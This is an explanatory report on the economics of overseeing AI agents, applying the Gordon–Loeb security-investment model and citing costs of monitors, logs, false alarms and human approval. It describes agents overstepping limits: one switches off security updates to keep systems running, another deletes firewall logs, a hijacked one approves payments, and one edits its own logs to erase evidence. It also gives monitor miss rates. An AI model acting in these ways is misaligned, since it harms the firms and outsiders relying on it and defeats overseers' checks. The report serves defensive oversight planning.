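# How much firms will spend on overseeing AI agents, and where they will underinvest

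## What firms buy when they oversee AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions itself, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. A chatbot gives its answer to a person who decides what to do with it, whereas an agent often takes a long series of actions without anyone checking each one. Companies already use agents to produce software and run parts of their business (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

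Every company that uses AI agents must decide how much to spend on watching, checking and limiting them. Oversight here means everything a firm pays for to prevent, detect or stop harmful agent actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives the usual definition of human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. The definition used here is wider because it also includes software that monitors agents.

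An agent usually involves two companies. The developer builds the AI model, and the deployer uses agents that run on it. Both pay for some oversight, but the deployer decides which accounts an agent can access and who must sign off on a payment.

### What an agent can damage

Most agents are built around a large language model, the kind of AI system that also powers chatbots. Developers connect it to tools, outside data, a memory and a planning procedure, but they cannot write down everything they want from it. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare this to a problem economists know from employment contracts: no contract or training objective covers every situation, so nobody can be sure what goal an agent is actually pursuing. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the US,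 Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives the example of an agent tasked with keeping a system running as much as possible, which might switch off security updates because they require reboots.

Some agent failures are minor. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. As Gardhouse and colleagues retell it, the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version, at the Wall Street Journal's offices, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. The losses stayed small mainly because the agents controlled only vending machines.

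The agencies use hypothetical cases to show what can happen when agents have wider access. In one, a company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad rights over finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's rights, which let the attacker change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. In another, someone outside the IT team asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the record of who came through the firewall.

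The damage can start with the agent's own error, a badly worded instruction or an attacker, and it can fall on people who never chose to use the agent. Customers can lose their data, and suppliers can lose money. Other companies can be harmed too. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) cites the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face as a case of costs to other firms.

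### Five kinds of oversight

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, groups good practice for agents under ten principles. Five purchases cover most of this practice: access limits, logs, automated monitors, human approval and audits. Some make a loss less likely, some make it smaller, and a few do both.

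Access limits restrict what an agent can reach. Under what security engineers call least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its current task requires. An agent with no right to make payments cannot make a wrong one, so the probability of that kind of loss falls to zero. An agent that can pay up to $5,000 can still make a wrong payment, but the limit keeps it small. Isolation also limits the size of a loss. If the agent that answers customers runs apart from the agent that issues refunds, an attacker who takes over the first does not automatically get control of the second. The agencies call this limiting the "blast radius". Access limits are probably the most dependable of the five, since they work even when nobody has noticed that anything is wrong.

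A log records what the agent did, with which tool and on whose authority. It prevents nothing on its own, but it lets people find a fault sooner and undo more of it, which makes the loss smaller, and it shows them what to fix, which makes the next loss less likely. As *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires certain high-risk systems to record events automatically, while Article 14 separately requires that people can oversee such systems during use, and keeping a log does not satisfy Article 14. Logs can also delay detection. In the purchasing example, the attacker acts under the agent's own identity, so the entries look legitimate. An agent that can edit its logs can destroy the evidence, so the agencies want agents to have no write access to them.

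Automated monitors are programs, sometimes a second AI model, that compare an agent's behaviour with rules or with its normal pattern and raise an alert or pause the agent if it deviates. Monitors that check actions before they happen make a loss less likely, while those that react afterwards limit its size. For example, if an agent issues wrong refunds at a steady rate, stopping it after ten minutes instead of an hour prevents five sixths of the loss. This requires a stop mechanism that the agent cannot tamper with. A rollback function, which reverses the agent's actions, reduces the loss further but does little for leaked data.

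Human approval means that an agent must wait for a person's permission before it acts. It works almost entirely by making losses less likely, because a reviewer who refuses a bad payment prevents the whole loss. Few firms could afford it for every action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes tiers: low-risk reading of data proceeds with a log entry, medium-risk operations go through an automatic check on the server, and external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and software deployments need fresh approval. Reviewers who see too many requests start to approve them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue, and the firm is then paying for reviews that no longer prevent much.

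Audits are periodic examinations of the whole system. Auditors look for permissions that have grown over time, review old logs and hire people to attack the system. This mostly lowers the probability of future losses, by finding weaknesses before attackers do. Sometimes an audit also limits the size of a loss already under way, such as a slow leak of customer data. The other four purchases tend to become less effective without audits, because nobody would otherwise learn that a monitor had stopped working.

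Economists use the term self-protection for spending that lowers the probability of a loss, such as buying an alarm, and self-insurance for spending that lowers its size, such as buying a safe. Both reduce the expected loss, which is what the budget depends on.

### When to stop spending

Expected loss is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its cost. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives the example of a 10% chance of having to pay $100,000, which is an expected loss of $10,000. Someone who faced that risk repeatedly would pay $10,000 on average each time. The calculation assumes risk neutrality, meaning that the person does not mind whether they pay $10,000 for certain or take the gamble. Someone who dislikes risk would pay more than $10,000 to avoid it.

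Shavell then asks how much care is worth taking against an accident that causes a loss of 100. The first five columns below are Shavell's. The last column, added here, covers a firm that bears only 40 of the loss while other people bear 60.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss, everyone | Total cost, everyone | Total cost to a firm that bears 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 6 |
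| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 9.2 |

Leave the last column aside for a moment. Going from no care to moderate care costs 3 and removes 5 of expected loss, so it pays. Going from moderate to high costs another 3 and removes only 2, so it does not. This is the marginal rule: spend until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss, and stop there. The reasoning holds for any budget that can vary smoothly. Write x for the spending, p(x) for the probability of a loss after that spending, and L for the size of the loss. The firm wants the smallest possible value of

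x + p(x)L,

and it gets there where −p′(x)L = 1. The left side is the expected loss that one more dollar removes; the right side is the dollar.

Some oversight reduces the size of the loss rather than its probability, so L can also depend on x. The rule then becomes −p′(x)L(x) − p(x)L′(x) = 1. For very small changes in spending, the savings from a lower probability and a smaller loss add up, but for larger changes the combined saving is less than the sum. Suppose a firm faces a 10% chance of losing $1m, an expected loss of $100,000. An approval step that halves the probability and an access limit that halves the loss would each save $50,000 on their own. With both, the firm has a 5% chance of losing $500,000, an expected loss of $25,000. The total saving is $75,000, so the second measure adds half as much as the first. A firm that adds up the savings each vendor promises separately will therefore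 overestimate the benefit.

A firm that spends the right amount on oversight should still expect some incidents. At the best level of care in Shavell's example, an accident still happens one time in ten. The highest level lowers that to 8%, but the extra care costs more than it saves. If the loss from an accident were above 150 instead of 100, the highest level would have the lowest total cost, but the 8% risk would remain. A firm can be sure of avoiding incidents only by not running the agent, which means giving up whatever the agent earns. So neither a single incident nor a quiet year proves whether a firm spent enough.

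The cyber security agencies sound stricter. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to put containment ahead of efficiency. This is partly because their readers include governments and operators of critical infrastructure, whose failures can hurt many people outside the organisation. The marginal rule also justifies a great deal of care when L is very large.

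### Two ways to spend too little

People who complain that firms underinvest in oversight can mean two quite different things, depending on whose losses they count.

The private optimum is the oversight spending that minimises the firm's own expected loss plus the cost of oversight. A firm that spends less than this has misjudged its own interest. Suppose a firm in Shavell's example bears the full loss of 100 but believes that moderate care, which costs 3, would reduce the chance of an accident only from 15% to 13%. It expects a saving of 2, so it decides against moderate care. The true expected saving was 5, so the firm is worse off by 2. With better information, it would choose to spend more.

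The socially optimal spend minimises everyone's expected loss plus the cost of oversight. If E is the harm to outsiders for which the firm does not pay, the sum to minimise is x + p(x)(L + E) instead of x + p(x)L. In the last column of the table, the firm bears a loss of 40, so its expected cost is 6 with no care and 7 with moderate care. It therefore takes no care, and better data would not change that choice. The total expected cost to everyone is then 15, whereas moderate care would reduce it to 13. The firm in this example takes no care until its own share of the loss exceeds 60.

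*The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (US Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) calls this "rational underinvestment" in its discussion of ordinary cyber security. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes the same case for agents. As checking an agent's work costs more relative to running the agent, it becomes rational for a firm to deploy the agent unchecked, and part of the risk passes to everyone else. In Pinter's model, AI investors consider their exposure to an economy-wide loss, but each treats the probability of that loss as given, even though together they raise it. These arguments about incentives explain why a gap between the two optima should exist, but they don't establish its size.

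The gap closes if the firm's expected cost rises to equal the harm. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) proves a version of this for an employee who decides how carefully to check AI-assisted work. The level of effort that is best for the employee is also best for society when the chance of an audit, multiplied by the fine, equals the damage that a defect does to others. If audits catch one defect in four and a defect does $1,000 of damage, the fine has to be $4,000. The proof assumes that whoever owes the fine can pay it.

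In Pinter's model, spending more on verification does not always raise welfare if AI capacity stays unchanged. Owners of AI agents can pay for verification that makes the agents less inclined to divert computing capacity from useful work. But when all firms verify more, they all want more workers, and wages rise because the supply of labour is fixed. Higher wages make the agents' useful work less profitable, which undoes part of the gain. A small coordinated shift of money from capacity to verification can still raise welfare.

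### An example firm

A hypothetical firm uses AI agents to pay suppliers and handle customer records. Without oversight, it faces a 20% chance each year of one serious agent incident, which would cost the firm $10m and outsiders a further $40m. The firm has assets worth $20m. These figures are invented and rounded to keep the arithmetic simple.

If the firm spends nothing on oversight, its own expected loss is 20% of $10m, or $2m a year. Counting outsiders' losses too, the expected loss is 20% of $50m, or $10m a year. Whether the firm has to pay for the outsiders' share depends on the law and its contracts, and if a court made it pay for everything, its $20m of assets would not be enough. How much the firm should spend on oversight depends on how quickly the 20% falls as spending rises, which can't be worked out from these four numbers.

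## How large the oversight budget should be

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, set out the conditions that a formula linking spending to risk should meet, then worked out how much a firm would spend. They wrote about computer security, where a firm might lose a customer list to theft, but noted that the model could help with other assets. Economists have been extending it since.

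### The Gordon–Loeb model

The model covers one threat over one period, such as a year. The vulnerability v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra. Gordon and Loeb assume that spending can lower v but cannot change how likely an attack is, so they combine the other two factors into L, the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. The expected loss without extra spending is then vL. Suppose the example firm's agents are certain to be attacked each year, so that L is $10m. With v at 0.2, vL is $2m.

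The firm spends an amount z on oversight. The loss-probability function S(z,v) gives the vulnerability that remains, and Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about it:

- S(z,0) = 0. An asset that nobody can harm stays safe whatever the firm spends.
- S(0,v) = v. A firm that spends nothing keeps the vulnerability it has.
- S falls as z rises, but each dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. It approaches zero without ever reaching it.

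The third assumption is the most demanding because it requires even the first dollar to do some good, which rules out any oversight with a set-up cost. Gordon and Loeb defend the assumption by supposing that the firm already has some basic security and is deciding how much to add.

The firm chooses z to maximise the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends:

[v − S(z,v)]L − z.

The best spend z* satisfies −S_z(z*,v)L = 1, where S_z is the change in S per extra dollar. This is the marginal rule again, under which the firm spends until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. If even the first dollar prevents less than that, the firm should spend nothing. The budget rises with L but always stays below vL, the expected loss without oversight, because oversight can't prevent more than that loss.

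Gordon and Loeb also assume that the firm is risk-neutral, and they exclude catastrophic losses because that assumption is unrealistic for losses that large. A $10m loss would cost the example firm half its assets, so its managers might reasonably want to spend more than the amounts below.

### The example firm's budget

The first of Gordon and Loeb's two families of functions is

S = v/(az + 1)^b,

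where a and b measure how productive the spending is. Take b = 1 and a = 10 per $m. The first $100,000 of oversight then halves the firm's risk, from 20% to 10%. The second $100,000 brings it to 6.7% and the third to 5%. Gordon and Loeb use the same value of a in their numerical illustrations. Nobody measured it.

The firm's total cost is z + vL/(az + 1). Setting the saving from one more dollar equal to one dollar gives avL/(az + 1)² = 1, and therefore

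z* = (√(avL) − 1)/a.

With avL = 20, the square root is about 4.47, so the example firm's private optimum, z*, is about $347,000, or 17% of the $2m expected loss without oversight. Spending this much reduces the risk of an incident from 20% to about 4.5% and the expected loss to $447,000. Oversight and remaining losses together then cost the firm an average of $794,000 a year.

The formula gives an oversight budget of zero when avL is 1, which here means an expected loss of $100,000. When the expected loss is smaller than that, the first dollar spent on oversight saves less than a dollar.

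| Expected loss without oversight | Best spend | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or less | $0 | 0% |
| $200,000 | $41,000 | 21% |
| $400,000 | $100,000 | 25% |
| $2m | $347,000 | 17% |
| $5m | $607,000 | 12% |

The share of its exposure that a firm should spend on oversight rises to 25% and then falls, so a firm that budgets a fixed percentage will spend too much on some agents and too little on others.

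The optimal budget can rise or fall as a increases. If oversight were ten times as productive, with a = 100, the example firm would need to spend only $131,000, and its risk would drop to 1.4%. With a = 2, it should spend $500,000, and the risk would still be 10%. With a = 0.5, it should spend nothing. A small budget can therefore mean either that a firm has found cheap controls that work or that it has found no controls worth buying.

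### When the most vulnerable assets get nothing

The second family is

S = v^(az + 1).

Here spending raises the vulnerability, v, to a higher power, which shrinks a middling probability quickly but barely lowers one that is already near 1. If the firm spends enough to make az equal 10, a vulnerability of 50% falls to about 0.05%, while a vulnerability of 99% falls only to about 90%.

Suppose losing either of two assets would cost the firm $400,000, again with a = 10 per $m. The first has a vulnerability of 50%. The first dollar spent protecting it saves $1.39, and the best spend is about $47,000. The second has a vulnerability of 80%, so its expected loss is $320,000 rather than $200,000. But the first dollar spent protecting it saves only 71 cents, and every later dollar saves less, so the firm should spend nothing on it. For these values, Gordon and Loeb find that protection is worth buying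 only when vulnerability is between roughly 10% and 70%.

One example of an asset not worth protecting is the news that a company wants to sell a division, because so many people know about it that watching them all would cost more than it saved. An agent that reads whatever outsiders send it, and can act on any of it, may be similarly hard to protect, since blocking one kind of malicious instruction leaves many others. But the firm can take away the agent's access, while it cannot make employees forget the sale, so leaving such an agent unwatched makes sense only if the firm has to run it.

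Under the first family, by contrast, the most vulnerable asset should get the most money for a given L. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) shows that budgets always rise with vulnerability if an extra dollar removes more risk from a more vulnerable asset. The first family meets this condition, but the second does not when v is high.

Under the second family, the firm also needs to know how its chance of a loss divides between the chance of an attack and the chance that the attack succeeds. Suppose the example firm's 20% comes from a 25% chance of an attack and an 80% chance that it succeeds, rather than from a certain attack with a 20% chance of success. The expected loss is still $2m, and the best spend under the first family is still $347,000, but under the second family it rises from $216,000 to $670,000. Few firms could say which of these cases describes their agents.

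### Why spending stays below 37% of the expected loss

Gordon and Loeb proved that for both families the best spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. For the example firm, that ceiling is $736,000. In many cases the ceiling is lower. In the first family it is 25% when b = 1 and 30% when b = 2, and it approaches 37% only as b becomes very large.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every function that meets their three assumptions. Lelarge showed that it holds whenever S is log-convex, meaning that its logarithm is a convex function of spending, z. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) credits an independent proof to *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule* (Baryshnikov, 2012).

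Log-convexity requires each extra dollar to cut the remaining risk by no larger a percentage than the dollar before. Gordon and Loeb's third assumption is weaker, requiring only that each extra dollar cut the risk by fewer percentage points than the one before. Suppose spending $100,000 reduces a risk from 20% to 10%, and spending another $100,000 reduces it to 3%. The drop shrinks from ten percentage points to seven, as the third assumption requires. But the first $100,000 removed 50% of the risk and the second removed 70% of what was left, so risk is not a log-convex function of spending.

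Lelarge's proof is short. Let R be the expected loss that remains at the best spend z*. The last dollar saves exactly one dollar there, so it removes a fraction 1/R of the remaining loss. Under log-convexity every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction. Working backwards through all z* dollars, the original expected loss must have been at least R·e^(z*/R). Writing u for z*/R, this gives

z*/(vL) ≤ u·e^(−u),

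and the right-hand side is never more than 1/e, the value it takes at u = 1. A firm therefore reaches the ceiling only if it spends exactly as much as it still expects to lose, and only if each dollar along the way cut the risk by the same percentage.

Lelarge's model gives a reason to expect log-convexity in practice. In it, a firm can buy several protections, each of which lets through some fraction of attacks independently of the others. If an automated check misses half of bad payments and a human reviewer misses a fifth of the rest, a tenth get past both. A sensible firm first buys the protection that cuts successful attacks by the largest percentage per dollar, so later purchases give a smaller percentage cut per dollar. Strictly, the argument also requires that firms can buy a fraction of a protection.

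Oversight of agents will not always meet this condition. Sometimes two controls overlap, as when the payments that get past the automated check also get past the reviewer. The second control is then worth less, so returns fall faster and the ceiling still holds. The ceiling can fail when one control depends on another. An alert achieves nothing unless someone can stop the agent, so a firm that has bought only alerts gets a much larger percentage cut in risk from adding a way to stop the agent than it got from the alerts.

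Gordon and Loeb treat the size of the loss, L, as fixed, but a stop mechanism or a payment limit reduces it. The proof still holds if S(z,v)L stands for the whole expected loss after spending, provided that each extra dollar cuts that expected loss by no larger a percentage than the dollar before.

### Oversight that breaks the ceiling

Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, answered Gordon and Loeb's open question by constructing functions for which the best spend is higher. They start from

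S = v(1 − z/b)^k,

where b is now the amount that would remove the risk completely. As spending approaches b, each dollar removes a larger share of what is left, which is the reverse of log-convexity. If k = 3 and removing the example firm's risk would cost $2.67m, the firm should spend $889,000, or 44% of its expected loss.

With k just above 2, the share approaches 50%. Willemson adjusts the tail of the function so that the risk never quite reaches zero, which makes the function meet all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions. Willemson considers the technical requirement that S have a continuous second derivative unnecessary. Without it, k can be close to 1 and the share approaches 100%, because risk falls almost in a straight line to zero as spending rises. A firm that can remove a $2m expected loss for $1.9m should do so, even though this means spending 95% of the expected loss.

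Willemson credits the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, who dropped the assumption that each dollar reduces risk by less than the one before. One of Hausken's functions is an S-shaped curve, along which the first dollars reduce risk a little, the middle ones a lot and the last ones a little again. This curve is probably more relevant to agents. Suppose that alerts are useful only if someone can respond at any hour, and that the smallest team that can do this costs $1m a year. The team would reduce the example firm's risk from 20% to 4%, which saves $1.6m of expected loss, while half the team would cost $500,000 and save nothing. The firm should therefore hire the full team and spend 50% of its expected loss.

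Fixed costs have the same effect, as Gordon and Loeb acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose the example firm must first pay $500,000 for a logging system that all other oversight depends on. It should still spend $347,000 on top, for a total of $847,000, or 42% of the expected loss. The firm is still far better off than with no oversight. Oversight stops being worthwhile only when the fixed cost passes about $1.2m, when the best budget drops from more than $1.5m to zero.

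*Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later guide to the model, cites Willemson and Hausken as showing that the 37% rule can fail when Lelarge's assumptions do not hold. The rule therefore applies to oversight that a firm can buy in small amounts with steadily declining returns. Access limits, extra human reviews and more frequent audits plausibly fit that description, but a monitoring system with a large set-up cost does not.

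The best oversight budget also depends on how attackers respond to it. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the defender spends first, and the attacker then decides how many attempts to make based on the cost of each attempt and the gain from a breach. A defence that stops 95% of attempts has about a 64% chance of failing at least once against someone who tries twenty times. The defender's best spending level is in general substantially higher than in Gordon and Loeb's model, even though Ebel and Mitra keep the assumption of log-convexity. It also jumps at certain levels of vulnerability instead of changing smoothly. These results apply to outsiders who try to hijack an agent, but not to an agent's honest mistakes, because an agent making such mistakes isn't looking for weak points in its oversight.

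### The rule applied to AI agents

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the 37% rule to agents. They add up the expected harm from all of an agent's actions and argue that a firm should spend no more than a third of that total on human review, automatic cut-offs, record-keeping systems and similar controls. They call spending more than this "over-insuring". They also warn against spending on the wrong things, such as elaborate review of low-stakes actions.

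The warning is sound, but the ceiling is stated too confidently. Record-keeping systems and automatic cut-offs have large set-up costs, which Gordon and Loeb's proof leaves out. A firm that spends 42% of its expected loss because it had to build a logging system first is not overspending. Firms also shouldn't treat a third as a target, because the right figure in the worked example was 17%, and doubling it to reach a third would waste money.

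Managers can also easily misapply the 37% ceiling, which is a share of the expected loss without the oversight in question. If the example firm already spends the optimal $347,000, it will record average losses of about $447,000 a year. A manager who takes 37% of that gets $165,000 and cuts the budget by more than half.

*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) extends the model beyond a single period. Attacks arrive in bursts because each one makes another more likely for a while. The firm can change its spending at any moment, and its defences lose value as they age. In the main example, an organisation faces about 60 attacks a year and loses $10,000 on average from each one that succeeds. The best policy reduces its expected losses from about $395,000 to $142,000 a year.

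That policy beats the best constant rate of spending by up to 15%, with the largest gains for organisations that start with weak defences. Most of the gain does not seem to come from reacting to bursts of attacks. Callegaro and colleagues found that a plan that varies over the year but ignores bursts came within 0.6% of the best policy when it used the right average number of attacks. When it assumed 27 attacks a year instead of about 61, it fell short by 7.6% to 11.4% for an organisation that started with no added protection. This suggests that a firm should get the average right before it pays for a budget that responds in real time. However, the model assumes that an attack during a burst does no more damage than one at any other time, which Callegaro and colleagues call restrictive. They also chose many of their numbers without reliable data on individual organisations.

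Gordon and Loeb revisit the question with Lei Zhou in a paper on cybersecurity budgeting. According to the University of Maryland's summary, *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), they keep 37% as a general benchmark and advise firms to update their estimates of the probability of attack, the potential loss and the productivity of spending as conditions change. The paper concerns attacks that AI makes more frequent and damaging, and the summary does not discuss agents that a firm runs itself. However, it lists obstacles that also apply to overseeing those agents: firms cannot see the savings from attacks they prevented, are extremely uncertain about the probability of a breach, and struggle to measure what their security spending achieves.

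### Whether a firm can find the numbers

All three inputs are hard to get for agents. The vulnerability and the loss depend on how a firm uses an agent, so the developer cannot publish them with the model. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, notes that the same AI model produces different losses for different customers, tasks and assets. It proposes that insurers price the risk from monitored records of what an agent did on a particular task for a particular customer.

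Darapaneni and colleagues compare an agent with a clerk who misreads a supplier's page. The clerk places one bad order, while the agent places every order that the page influences until someone corrects the page or stops the agent. They acknowledge that nobody has measured, for agents in real use, the harm per unreviewed action or how far errors spread.

The function S is even harder to estimate, because the firm would need to know what would have happened at other levels of spending. A firm can learn about minor errors by reviewing a sample of the agent's actions, but serious incidents are too rare for that. At the example firm's best level of spending, one happens about every 22 years. By then the firm will have replaced its agents many times, so it can learn little about the new ones from the old record.

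The budget doesn't have to be exact, because near the best spend, a little more oversight costs about as much as it saves. Suppose the example firm's expected loss is $2m. If the firm believes it is $1m, it spends $216,000 instead of $347,000, and its total cost is about $54,000 a year higher than it could have been. If it believes the loss is $4m, it spends $532,000 and is worse off by the same amount. Larger errors matter much more, and being wrong by a factor of ten in either direction costs the firm $661,000 a year. There is no reliable data on serious agent incidents, so an error of that size is quite possible.

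This tolerance also depends on the shape of S. If oversight works only above a minimum scale, a firm that underestimates its risk may buy none, or spend money on a system too small to work.

The Gordon-Loeb model treats v and L as fixed before the firm decides what to spend. This assumption fits agents less well than it fits the customer lists Gordon and Loeb had in mind, because a firm that uses agents sets much of its own exposure through the access it gives them. The example firm could halve its expected loss by halving the payments it entrusts to agents, without spending anything on oversight, though it would also give up some of what the agents earn.

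## What monitoring and human review cost

A firm that oversees its agents pays for computing power to run monitors, storage for logs, and people's time to review alerts. Delays while agents wait for checks add to the cost, as do false alarms, which take up reviewers' time without preventing anything. Some monitors have become far cheaper to run since 2025, but reviewers' time has not. The dispute over whether firms can afford to check their agents is largely about how much reviewer time they will need.

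### Computing power

The best-documented figures are for Anthropic's safety classifiers, AI models that screen conversations with Claude and block dangerous ones. The first version added 23.7% to the computing cost of running Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates such costs by counting how much text each classifier would have to process in a sample of 1,000 real exchanges. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added cost of the latest version at about 1%.

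Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's own paper on the new version, show that most of the saving came from tiered checking. A cheap check screens every exchange, and a more expensive one looks only at those the first finds suspicious. If the first check costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share f of exchanges goes on to the second, the average cost is

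c₁ + f·c₂.

In the first tiered version, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and f was about 10%, so the average cost was 43% of c₂. The first check accounted for more than three quarters of that. The team then replaced the first check with a probe, a small formula applied to calculations the model already makes as it writes. The probe costs almost nothing to run and passed on only 5.5% of exchanges, so the average cost fell to about 5.5% of c₂, an eighth of what it had been. The final system needs 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation. Since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%, this is consistent with Anthropic's figure of about 1%.

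These classifiers target misuse, such as attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons. They do not look for an agent that is about to pay the wrong supplier. A deployer that rents its model also can't copy the method, because only the company running the model can read its internal calculations.

OpenAI has published a much higher figure for agents. It monitors its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing needed for this at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored, with large differences between tasks. OpenAI also starts with probes that need little computing, then escalates to automated investigators that check an agent's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, destructive behaviour or unauthorised access, so tiering alone doesn't bring the figure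 down to 1%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said that the figure reflects internal research, so a firm with simpler agents might need less. OpenAI now also monitors all outside use of its GPT-6 Astra model with tools, at what it calls significant cost.

For a firm that spends $500,000 a year on running agents, monitoring would cost $5,000 at 1% of that spending and $100,000 at 20%. The higher figure is more than a quarter of the $347,000 that the example firm should spend on all its oversight. Deployers don't always pay for monitoring themselves. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), individual and team subscribers to Claude Code, its programming agent, no longer pay for the monitor that checks the agent's actions.

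The choice of agent also affects the cost. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power.

### Logs

Plain-text logs cost little to store, but reading them takes a lot of staff time. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a study by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, cites an experiment in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words. A person would need about half an hour to read it. A million logs of that length would take up about 45 gigabytes, which costs a few dollars a month to store at ordinary cloud prices.

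Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) are more worried about storage. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, they argue that a bank using agents to sign up new clients could not practically keep and process a record of every reasoning step and tool call, partly because several companies would hold pieces of the record. They give no figure. Full logs may be far longer than the messages alone because they can include every document an agent has read, and making them searchable costs extra.

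They suggest sampling, a remedy from computer security, where a system might record one data packet in every 1,000. This works for common errors but not for rare ones. If 10 actions in a million are harmful and the firm logs one action in 1,000, the log has only about a 1% chance of containing any of the 10. Their other suggestion, to keep detailed logs only for high-stakes agents, works better for rare losses.

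### False alarms

Suppose a firm's agents take 1m actions, 10 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 9 of the 10. The monitor also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless actions, or about 1,000 of them. Each alert takes five minutes to review, which costs $5 at $60 an hour. The firm pays $5,045 for 1,009 reviews, or about $560 for each harmful action caught. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, the firm pays for 10,009 reviews, and each harmful action caught costs about $5,560.

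In general, the cost per catch is

r·[1 + f(1 − q)/(q·s)],

where r is the cost of a review, q the share of actions that are harmful, s the share of those that the monitor catches and f now the false-alarm rate. When harmful actions are rare, this cost is almost proportional to f. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% saves about 90% of the cost per catch, whereas raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% saves only 9%.

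Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a two-stage monitor that checks an agent's actions. The fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions taken by Anthropic employees' agents. A slower second stage, which rechecks only flagged actions, reduced this to 0.4%. But it also cleared some dangerous actions, which raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on a separate set of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions.

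The table applies these rates to the same million actions, with every alert going to a $5 reviewer.

| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Harmful actions caught | Review bill | Cost per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, precise | 0.1% | 9 | $5,045 | $560 |
| Anthropic's, both stages | 0.4% | 8.3 | $20,000 | $2,400 |
| Hypothetical, less precise | 1% | 9 | $50,045 | $5,560 |
| Anthropic's, first stage only | 8.5% | 9.3 | $425,000 | $45,500 |
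| None: people review everything | – | 10, if they miss nothing | $5m | $500,000 |

If the example firm's agents take a million actions a year, reviewing the first stage's alerts would cost more than the firm's whole $347,000 budget. The second stage saves about $405,000 but dismisses about one harmful action that the first stage flagged, so the firm should do without it only if a harmful action costs more than about $390,000. That threshold is rough because the miss rates come from only 52 cases. Tiering always misses some harmful actions because, as *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI hardware, points out, the stronger check examines only what the cheaper one flags.

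Anthropic avoids most of the cost of human review by not sending alerts to people. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and tries another approach. A person steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. If a retry costs five cents instead of $5, each catch in the second row of the table costs about $24. This is possible because the monitor can block actions itself; if it could only flag them, someone would still have to investigate.

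### Delay

An agent has to wait if its actions are checked beforehand. Checking them afterwards avoids the delay but may be too late to prevent harm. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone stopped it.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If each false alarm stopped an agent for half an hour, and the agent's work was worth $200 an hour, a thousand false alarms would cost $100,000 in lost work, about 20 times as much as the reviews.

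Anthropic reports that firms using Claude Code's monitor instead of asking a person to approve each action produce about 25% more code submissions. Those firms chose to switch, so some of them may have been more productive anyway. Slower firms may also lose business to faster competitors, so delay may cost them more than the lost hours.

### How carefully people check

The $560 figure assumes that the reviewer recognises every harmful action the monitor flags. Anthropic measured how well people do this by paying 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Each session included a permission request that showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor blocked 89% of them. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

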